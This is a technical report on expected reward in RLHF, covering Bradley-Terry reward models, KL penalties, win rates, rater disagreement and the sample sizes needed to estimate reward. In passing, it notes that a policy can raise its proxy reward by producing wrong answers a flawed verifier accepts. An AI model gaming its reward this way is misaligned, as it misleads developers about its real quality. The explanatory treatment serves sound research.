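# Expected reward in RLHF: what it measures, how it is estimated from samples, and what estimation noise does to training

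## What is expected reward, and why must it be estimated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. The model responds to prompts, a scoring system gives each response a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more probable. The algorithm is designed to increase the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the prompts the model might receive and all the responses it might write. Nobody can calculate this average for a real language model, so developers use a sample of responses to estimate both the average and the change to the model that would raise it. Any errors in these estimates carry over into the next version of the model.

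### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampler picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it picks a special end marker. The probability of a complete response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it:

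$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a *policy*. One response, sampled from the policy and then scored, is a *rollout*.

The usual RLHF pipeline has three stages, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) traces to a 2020 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example prompts and responses, typically written by people. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model,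 now called the policy, responds to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. This repeats with new batches, thousands of times or more. The data sets can be fairly small. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives figures for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early pattern: roughly 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

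Comparisons are the raw material because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a good one, let alone to write down a formula for goodness. The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}}.$$

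A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to every score would change no prediction. An expected reward of 2.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another policy's expected reward under the same reward model and on the same prompts.

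For some tasks an automatic check, a *verifier*, can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a program against a set of unit tests, and usually returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the reward is always 0 or 1, expected reward is the success rate. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GRPO, a training algorithm common in this kind of work, the reward is typically a score for correctness plus a score for following the required format, so it runs from 0 to 2. Many recipes use both verifiers and reward models. Lambert describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ran a long phase of training against verifiers and then a final phase that mixed verifiers with preference reward models. The mathematics of estimation is the same for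 both kinds of reward, but results from experiments with an exact answer check may not carry over to learned reward models, which introduce a source of error that the check avoids.

### The objective

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which the prompts come and $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

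The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities, so training moves probability from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones while each response's score stays fixed. $J$ also depends on the distribution of prompts. Developers rarely know which distribution users will send, and Zhou and colleagues note that in practice a finite set of prompts is used instead, so any guarantee about the estimates applies to that set.

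Most RLHF work maximises a modified version of $J$. A policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint tends to drift into text that scores well and reads badly; Ahmadian and colleagues report that the text loses coherence. The standard remedy is a charge for moving away from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

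$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Averaging the adjusted reward $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over those responses gives the same objective. A response twice as probable under the policy as under the reference has about $0.69\beta$ deducted from its reward. A response half as probable gets a bonus of the same size, but the average deduction is never negative. A graph of "reward" during training can show either $r$ or the adjusted reward, and these can move in opposite directions. The KL penalty has become less common with the move to verifiers, and Lambert notes that many implementations for reasoning models turn it off entirely.

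### One action or many

Reinforcement learning grew up around agents that act repeatedly, such as a program playing a game, and collect rewards along the way. Its central quantity is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from some moment on, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A language model fits this scheme if each token counts as an action and the text so far counts as the state. But the reward model or verifier scores only the finished response, so every reward before the last token is zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from every position in the response therefore equals the final reward, $r(x,y)$. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that it makes more sense to treat the whole response as one action. This turns the task into a bandit problem, in which the model makes one choice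 for each prompt and receives one reward.

RLHF almost always uses $\gamma = 1$, because the opening of an answer may matter as much as its end. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a response of 1,000 tokens, the return at the first token would be less than a ten-thousandth of the reward. The token-by-token description is still useful for PPO, the algorithm used in early RLHF systems, which applies the KL penalty at every token. The adjusted return then varies along the response, even though the total is the same as if the whole penalty were applied at the end.

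In tasks with several turns, expected reward has to average over the environment's behaviour as well as the model's. When a model only extends its own text, the next state follows with certainty from the token it chooses. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that this stops being true once user replies, tool outputs and other feedback enter. For example, a coding agent issues a command, a computer runs it, and the output becomes part of what the model reads next. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) defines expected reward as the expected discounted return over whole episodes that the policy and the environment produce together. Rewards may also arrive before the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the single-turn and agent objectives, and gives the agent's version rewards for intermediate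 progress and a discount below 1, in which case the return and the final reward differ. Many agent tasks still give a single reward when the episode ends, as *SAPO* (2026) describes, and without discounting the return equals that reward. Even then, the environment adds randomness, because the same commands can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

### A sum with too many terms

For any one response, a developer can compute the probability by multiplying token probabilities and get the reward by running the reward model or verifier. But computing $J$ exactly would require doing this for every possible response, and there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Reasoning models write far longer responses; Lambert mentions answers of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish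 with negligible probability, but finding the ones that matter requires sampling from the model to see which responses it tends to write.

So developers draw $P$ prompts, have the policy write $G$ responses to each, and average the $N = PG$ rewards:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y_i).$$

A rule like this, which turns a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity, is called an *estimator*. A different sample would have produced a different guess.

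Suppose a policy responds to a large set of prompts, and a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The policy succeeds with probability 0.9 on a third of the prompts, 0.5 on another third, and 0.1 on the rest. The *value* of a prompt, $V(x)$, is the policy's expected reward on that prompt, which here equals the probability of success. The *advantage* of a response is its reward minus the prompt's value, $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$.

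| Prompts | Value | Variance of the reward | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy third | 0.9 | 0.09 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Middle third | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hard third | 0.1 | 0.09 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

A correct answer has a large positive advantage on a hard prompt and almost none on an easy one. Within each row, the advantage averages to zero. Value and advantage can also be defined partway through a response, where the value is the expected reward given the text so far and a token's advantage is how much choosing it changes that expectation.

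Expected reward is the average of the values, $J = (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5$. The *variance* of a quantity, its average squared distance from its mean, measures how widely it scatters. A reward of 0 or 1 with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, shown in the third column of the table. The average of that column, 0.1433, is the variance within prompts, which comes from randomness in the policy's responses. The values have a variance of $(0.4^2 + 0 + 0.4^2)/3 = 0.1067$. This is the variance between prompts, which comes from randomness in which prompts are drawn. The two add up to 0.25, the variance of a single reward from a randomly drawn prompt.

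Suppose a developer draws 100 prompts at random and samples one response to each. Averaging $N$ independent rewards divides the variance by $N$, so the variance of $\hat{J}$ is 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05, is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and its own mean. About two thirds of such experiments would give a figure between 0.45 and 0.55. A standard error of 0.005 would take 10,000 prompts. (Several responses to the same prompt share that prompt's difficulty, so they reduce the variance within prompts and leave the variance between prompts alone.)

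*Bias* is the difference between the estimator's mean and the true value. The plain average is unbiased if the prompts come from $\mathcal{D}$ and the responses come from the current policy. Suppose that a filter drops every hard prompt. The estimates will then centre on 0.7 instead of the true value of 0.5, a bias of 0.2 that more sampling will not remove. The *mean squared error* is the squared bias plus the variance. With 100 responses, it is $0.04 + 0.0021 = 0.0421$ for the filtered estimate, almost all of it from bias, and 0.0025 for the unfiltered one, about seventeen times smaller. A biased estimator can still have the lower error if its bias is small and it reduces the variance enough, and several methods in RLHF accept some bias for this reason.

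### Where the error comes from

With few samples, the estimate is noisy. This noise is the 0.05 error in the example, and it is the only error that more rollouts will reduce. It also affects the estimate of the policy gradient, which is computed from the same rollouts as the reported score. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest.

Another error arises when the responses come from a different policy. Generating text is slow, so large training systems often keep generating with an older copy of the model while the current one trains. Lambert explains that even with identical parameters, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. If the older copy succeeds on the three types of prompt with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, its average reward approaches 0.433 as it writes more responses.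 That is the older policy's expected reward, so the developer has to reweight the responses to estimate the current policy's.

The reward itself can also be wrong. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats preference data as a proxy for something that nobody can specify exactly, and a verifier can misjudge answers. The score used in training is the *proxy reward*, and the quality it stands for is the *target reward*. In the example, a verifier that rejects one correct answer in ten and accepts one wrong answer in twenty would give an expected reward of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475$, only slightly below the true value of $0.5$. The verifier's errors are more dangerous in training, because the policy can raise its proxy reward by writing more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

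## When is the average reward a good measure of performance?

Even an exact value of $J$ would help a developer only if a higher average reward meant a better policy. This requires that, given the developer's goal, good responses can make up for bad ones at a fixed rate, and that the sizes of the rewards reflect that rate. Rational choice theory supports averaging under fairly clear conditions, but rewards learned from comparisons meet them only in part.

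### Which goals an expected reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, on which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, a history being everything an agent has observed and done. When a language model answers a single prompt, the history is the prompt and the response, and each policy amounts to one such distribution. An expected cumulative reward can express the goal if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s:

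- Completeness: given any two distributions $A$ and $B$, the developer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a developer who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ also prefers $A$ to $C$.
- Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same share of any third distribution $C$ leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

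These four axioms guarantee that every outcome has a utility and that the developer always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, allows the utility of a history to be split into rewards for its steps. It requires that putting the same step $t$ before any two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the futures. A goal such as "do something different the second time" breaks this rule, because the better second action depends on the first. The axiom hardly matters when one score covers the whole response, since that score can depend on both actions.

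Finding a person's utilities requires asking about gambles. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the standard construction, in which the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of an outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the person would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. RLHF annotators compare one response with another and are never asked about gambles, so nothing in the procedure ensures that a reward model's score is a utility in this sense.

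Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the completeness axiom, which assumes that any two outcomes can be compared. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, and a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common unit of measurement. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two things can be compared only in some respect, as a stick and a billiard ball can be compared in length or mass. An annotator given a frank answer and a gentle one will pick one anyway, and training turns that choice into a trade-off between frankness and gentleness that the annotator may never have held. A developer still has to choose, because some policy has to be released to users. Abel and colleagues do not reject rewards, but they ask designers to know which goals the axioms exclude.

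Some of the excluded goals are ordinary. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average harm is at most 0.1. Policy $A$ has helpfulness 1 and harm 0.1, and policy $B$ has helpfulness 3 and harm 0.2. Only $A$ meets the limit, so the developer prefers $A$. Mixing each policy half and half with one that refuses every request, and so scores 0 on both counts, gives helpfulness 0.5 and 1.5, and harm 0.05 and 0.1. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the one containing $B$. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

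### Equal averages, different worst cases

A policy that earns a reward of 1 on every response has the same average reward as one that earns 1.2 on 95% of responses and −2.8 on the other 5%. If the bad 5% consists of dangerous medical advice, most developers would want the first policy, but they would have no reason to choose it based on average reward alone.

A defender of expected reward can reply that −2.8 is then the wrong number. If dangerous advice deserves −20, the second policy's average drops to 0.14 and the ranking is correct. The four axioms allow any amount of caution about bad outcomes, as long as the utilities include it. But they rule out some attitudes to risk, and Abel and colleagues cite a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais as the well-known counterexample. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million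 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so the independence axiom rules out holding both preferences.

In RLHF, nobody has set the reward model's scores so that maximising their average produces the right amount of caution. Some researchers therefore optimise the worst outcomes directly. One objective for this is *conditional value at risk*, the average reward among the worst $\alpha$-fraction of responses to a prompt, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts with the usual mean objective. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it is 1 for the steady policy and −2.8 for the other. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) similarly objects that limits on average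 harm guarantee nothing about the worst responses. It instead requires that, at every level of harm, the new policy exceed that level no more often than the reference policy does.

The loss may also fall on particular users. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) contains a lemma about policies that must serve many weightings of several objectives. Suppose one policy beats another by $\Delta$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the weightings and trails by $\Delta$ on the rest. Its average is higher by $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\Delta$, so it ranks first on average whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half, even though its worst case is lower by $\Delta$.

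When a verifier gives a reward of either 0 or 1, the success rate on a prompt determines the whole reward distribution for that prompt, including its tail. But the average over all prompts still doesn't show how success rates differ between them. The policy in the earlier example, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, has the same expected reward as one that succeeds half the time on every prompt.

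### What a Bradley-Terry reward model identifies

Training a reward model on comparisons means minimising

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where both responses answer the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, and so does adding $b(x)$, any function of the prompt, because it cancels in the difference. No quantity of comparisons can therefore favour one $b$ over another. The zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt separately, and where it ends up depends on accidents such as the network's starting parameters.

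Adding $b(x)$ changes the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ to

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[b(x)].$$

The extra term is the same for every policy, so the difference $J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)$ does not change as long as both averages cover the same prompts. Averages over different prompts can differ because of this term alone, so an average of 2.1 on coding prompts and 0.4 on poetry prompts does not show that a model is better at coding. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that when training must keep some group's average reward above a threshold, the threshold has no meaning until someone chooses the reward's zero point. Subtracting a prompt's value from the reward avoids the problem, because $b(x)$ cancels in the resulting advantage.

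Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, consider asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Enough such comparisons would fix the prompts' reward zero points relative to one another, leaving only one constant undetermined for the whole scale.

The unit of reward comes from an assumption about noise. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the same one on every prompt. The size of one point of reward therefore depends on how much annotators' biases vary. If they actually varied twice as much on poetry as on coding, the reward model would fit differences between poems at half their proper size, and the average over all prompts would give improvements in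 poetry half the weight they deserve. The model could still predict annotators' choices perfectly, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the error.

### Average reward or win rate

Many evaluations report a *win rate* instead, the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's response to one from a fixed opponent. The two measures can disagree about whether a policy has improved. Suppose a new policy gains 0.3 points over the old one on nine prompts in ten and loses 3 points on the tenth. Its mean reward changes by

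$$0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 3 = -0.03.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new response wins with probability $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$ on the nine prompts and $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.047$ on the tenth, so the win rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.574 + 0.1 \times 0.047 \approx 0.52.$$

The new policy wins slightly more than half of the comparisons while its average reward falls. A terrible response costs the win rate one lost comparison and no more. (Win rate is an average as well, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that two policies with the same win rate can have very different tails.)

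Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that everything in this area should be understood through win rate. They set two conditions on an evaluation. For a single prompt, response and opposing response, its value should rise with the probability that annotators prefer the response. Over many of them, it should weight each by how often it occurs. They prove that only evaluations of the form

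$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi,\,y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(\Pr(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

meet both conditions, where $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Ordinary win rate is the case $h(p) = p$. Average reward also belongs to this family if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Let $h$ be the logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which undoes $\sigma$. The expression becomes

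$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] = J(\pi) - J(\pi_0),$$

so average reward is the logit win rate shifted by a constant, the opponent's own average. The theorem leaves the choice of $h$ open, and with it the question of how much a near-certain loss should count. The logit stretches the ends of the scale. An improvement from 95% to 99% is worth 1.65 points of reward and one from 50% to 54% only 0.16, whereas ordinary win rate counts both as four percentage points.

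Zhang and Ranganath's stronger argument is that the win rate requires fewer assumptions than the average reward. The comparison probabilities alone identify the win rate, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also notes. Interpreting an average reward as a logit win rate also requires the Bradley-Terry model, which is a strong assumption. Under this model, if annotators prefer one response to a second 60% of the time, and the second to a third 70% of the time, they must prefer the first to the third 77.8% of the time, which may not be true of real annotators.

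When the model does hold, Zhang and Ranganath prove that every $h$ has the same optimal policy. The response with the highest reward on a prompt also has the best chance against any opponent, so an unconstrained policy should pick it whatever $h$ is. With a KL penalty or limited capacity, the best policy can depend on $h$, but the choice made little consistent difference in their experiments. They trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two preference data sets, using three versions of $h$, four strengths of KL penalty, and both learned preference models and the judge model that had labelled the data. With a Bradley-Terry reward model on one data set and a penalty of 0.1, training with the logit gave a win rate of 69.4% against the starting model, and training with plain win rate gave 69.9%. How well training minimised its loss predicted the final win rate better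 than any of these choices did.

The choice of metric can affect theoretical conclusions about a method. Best-of-N sampling draws several responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. An analysis by Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal in expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved it optimal in win rate when the number of samples is well chosen. They also measured the reward model's error by how often it misranks pairs of responses, instead of by squared error, so the change of metric does not fully explain the different conclusions.

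With a verifier there is little to argue about. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$ and the opponent with probability $q$, and a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q),$$

which ranks policies exactly as the success rate does.

For open-ended tasks, the average reward has the advantage of counting how much better or worse each response is. If the policy lost its 3 points on the tenth prompt of the example by getting a drug dose wrong, a win rate of 52% would not show how serious that error was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that learns only which response won can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their illustration, one model is better by 0.2 on each of two prompts, and the other is better by 100 on a third,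 where it corrects a critical medical error. Counting wins favours the first model, although the second is better on average.

Their argument also counts against the usual average reward. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry scores reflect how reliably people choose, so the two gaps in score are about equally large, and the 3-point loss in the example could be either. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected these judgments for more than 25,000 pairs, and annotators reported that labelling took only 6–10% longer. Training on the amounts cut the squared error in predicting held-out amounts by 56% compared with training on the choices alone, and the resulting models did better on Arena-Hard,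 a benchmark of preference judgments. The error figure probably overstates the method's advantage, since a model trained only on choices cannot learn the size of the payments. The payments were also hypothetical, and the theory assumes a single coherent set of preferences, the developer's.

### What the average means when raters disagree

Comparison data usually pool the choices of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a single Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This result assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. When there are only two responses, the ranking is a majority vote.

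Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. It learns from users' choices whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and gain 0.1 each if the assistant leaves the grant out, while the other 20% gain 5 each if it mentions the grant. Mentioning it raises average utility by $0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.92$. But the response that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread indicates hidden disagreement like this.

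The votes in this example are deterministic. When people choose with some randomness, the strength of their preferences does affect the data, but too weakly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows, for a model with linear utilities, that RLHF recovers an average of people's utilities weighted by the slope of the curve $\sigma$. That slope is 0.25 for someone indifferent and 0.045 for someone who favours one response by 3 points, so the people who care most lose influence.

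In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this can reduce average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y) - u(y')))$, where $\kappa$ sets how consistently users choose the response they like better. (The paper's symbol for $\kappa$ is $\beta$, which in this report is the strength of the KL penalty.) The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

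No method can reach 1 if each user supplies only one comparison, however many users there are. The proof balances a passionate minority against a lukewarm majority. Let $\kappa = 5$, and let 1% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.004. The two groups almost exactly cancel, and a small adjustment to the numbers makes every response win half of its comparisons. Nothing in the data then singles out the special one. Yet its average utility is 0.01, against about 0.004 for the others, so a method that can only guess among many responses gets roughly 2.5 times less than it could have. In general, the distortion of any method is at least

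$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival can beat in head-to-head comparisons, attains this bound. RLHF without a KL limit does worse, with a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$ and at most the square of the bound, or 6.4 at $\kappa = 5$.

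With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which most comparisons involve a popular one that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the comparison between the other two responses, which are the only ones the policy can realistically produce. In their reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference model writes. They find that, without the mismatch, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible. This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on the reference model's responses.

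These bounds are for the worst possible population, so they do not measure how much utility real users lose. Gölz and colleagues point out that the bounds also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley-Terry model to votes from many people on many kinds of task. In the worst case, another model on the list could be about $\kappa$ times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

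## How many sampled responses does it take to measure expected reward?

A policy that succeeds half the time will rarely succeed on exactly half of the sampled responses. The typical error in the sample average depends on the number of responses and the number of different prompts they answer. For example, one response to each of 4,000 prompts gives an average about twice as precise as eight responses to each of 500 prompts, although both require 4,000 responses.

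### The variance of the sample mean

Suppose a developer draws $P$ prompts independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and samples $G$ responses to each from the policy under test. Let $r_{ij}$ be the reward for response $j$ to prompt $i$. The estimate is the average of the prompt means:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \bar r_i, \qquad \bar r_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_{ij}.$$

For a given prompt, every reward has mean $V(x_i)$, the prompt's value, and so does $\bar r_i$. Over random draws of the prompt, $V(x_i)$ has mean $J$. So $\hat J$ is an unbiased estimate of $J$ for any $P$ and $G$, even for a single response.

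To find the variance, write each reward as the prompt's value plus the response's advantage. Averaging $G$ independent advantages divides their variance by $G$. The value does not average out in this way, because all $G$ responses share it. Call the variance between prompts $\sigma_b^2$ and the variance within prompts $\sigma_w^2$. Each prompt mean then has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/G$, and averaging over $P$ independent prompts gives

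$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{PG}.$$

In the earlier example, the policy succeeds with probability 0.9 on a third of the prompts, 0.5 on another third and 0.1 on the rest, so $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1067$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.1433$.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Between-prompt part (millionths) | Within-prompt part (millionths) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
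| 500 | 1 | 213 | 287 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 8 | 213 | 36 | 0.016 |
| 500 | unlimited | 213 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 27 | 36 | 0.008 |

If the 500 prompts happen to include too many hard ones, all eight responses to each of those prompts will tend to fail, and the extra responses will repeat the error. The correlation between two rewards for the same prompt is $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2) = 0.43$. Compared with the same number of independent rewards, the variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (G-1)\rho$, which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. Here the factor is 3.99, so the 4,000 responses are worth about 1,000 independent ones. A developer who treated them as independent would report a standard error of 0.008, half the true figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this kind of pooling and recommends averaging within each prompt first.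 The standard error then comes from the scatter of the $P$ means:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P(P-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{P} (\bar r_i - \hat J)^2}.$$

When prompts are plentiful, one response to each gives the most precise average for a fixed number of rollouts. (Training differs because several algorithms need multiple responses to the same prompt.) When prompts are scarce, extra responses help until $\sigma_w^2/G$ is small compared with $\sigma_b^2$. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

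If a developer cares only about a fixed set of prompts, the between-prompt variance doesn't contribute to the error, and eight responses to each of the 500 prompts give a standard error of 0.006. This measures how much the score would vary if the developer reran the test on the same prompts. It doesn't include uncertainty about how the policy would do on other prompts from $\mathcal{D}$.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the policy favour its most probable tokens, also makes reruns agree more closely. But it changes the policy, and therefore the expected reward, and it can increase the variance between prompts. Suppose a policy's probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero the policy always gives its more probable answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1, and Miller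 calculates that the variance triples to 1/4.

### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent rewards has an approximately normal distribution, so about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of $J$. With one response per prompt and a reward variance of $\sigma^2$, keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence takes

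$$N = \frac{1.96^2\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

responses. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the largest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1, this comes to about 9,600. A policy that succeeded with probability 0.9 on every prompt would need only about 3,500. With eight responses per prompt, the three-type example needs about 4,800 prompts, and therefore 38,000 responses.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that does not rely on the normal approximation. For $N$ independent rewards between $a$ and $b$,

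$$\Pr\big(|\hat J - J| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for confidence $1-\delta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 18,400. It is nearly twice the normal figure because it holds for every distribution on that range and at every sample size. With several responses per prompt, the inequality applies to the prompt means, and it still requires 18,400 prompts, because it uses only the range of the means and takes no account of their smaller variance.

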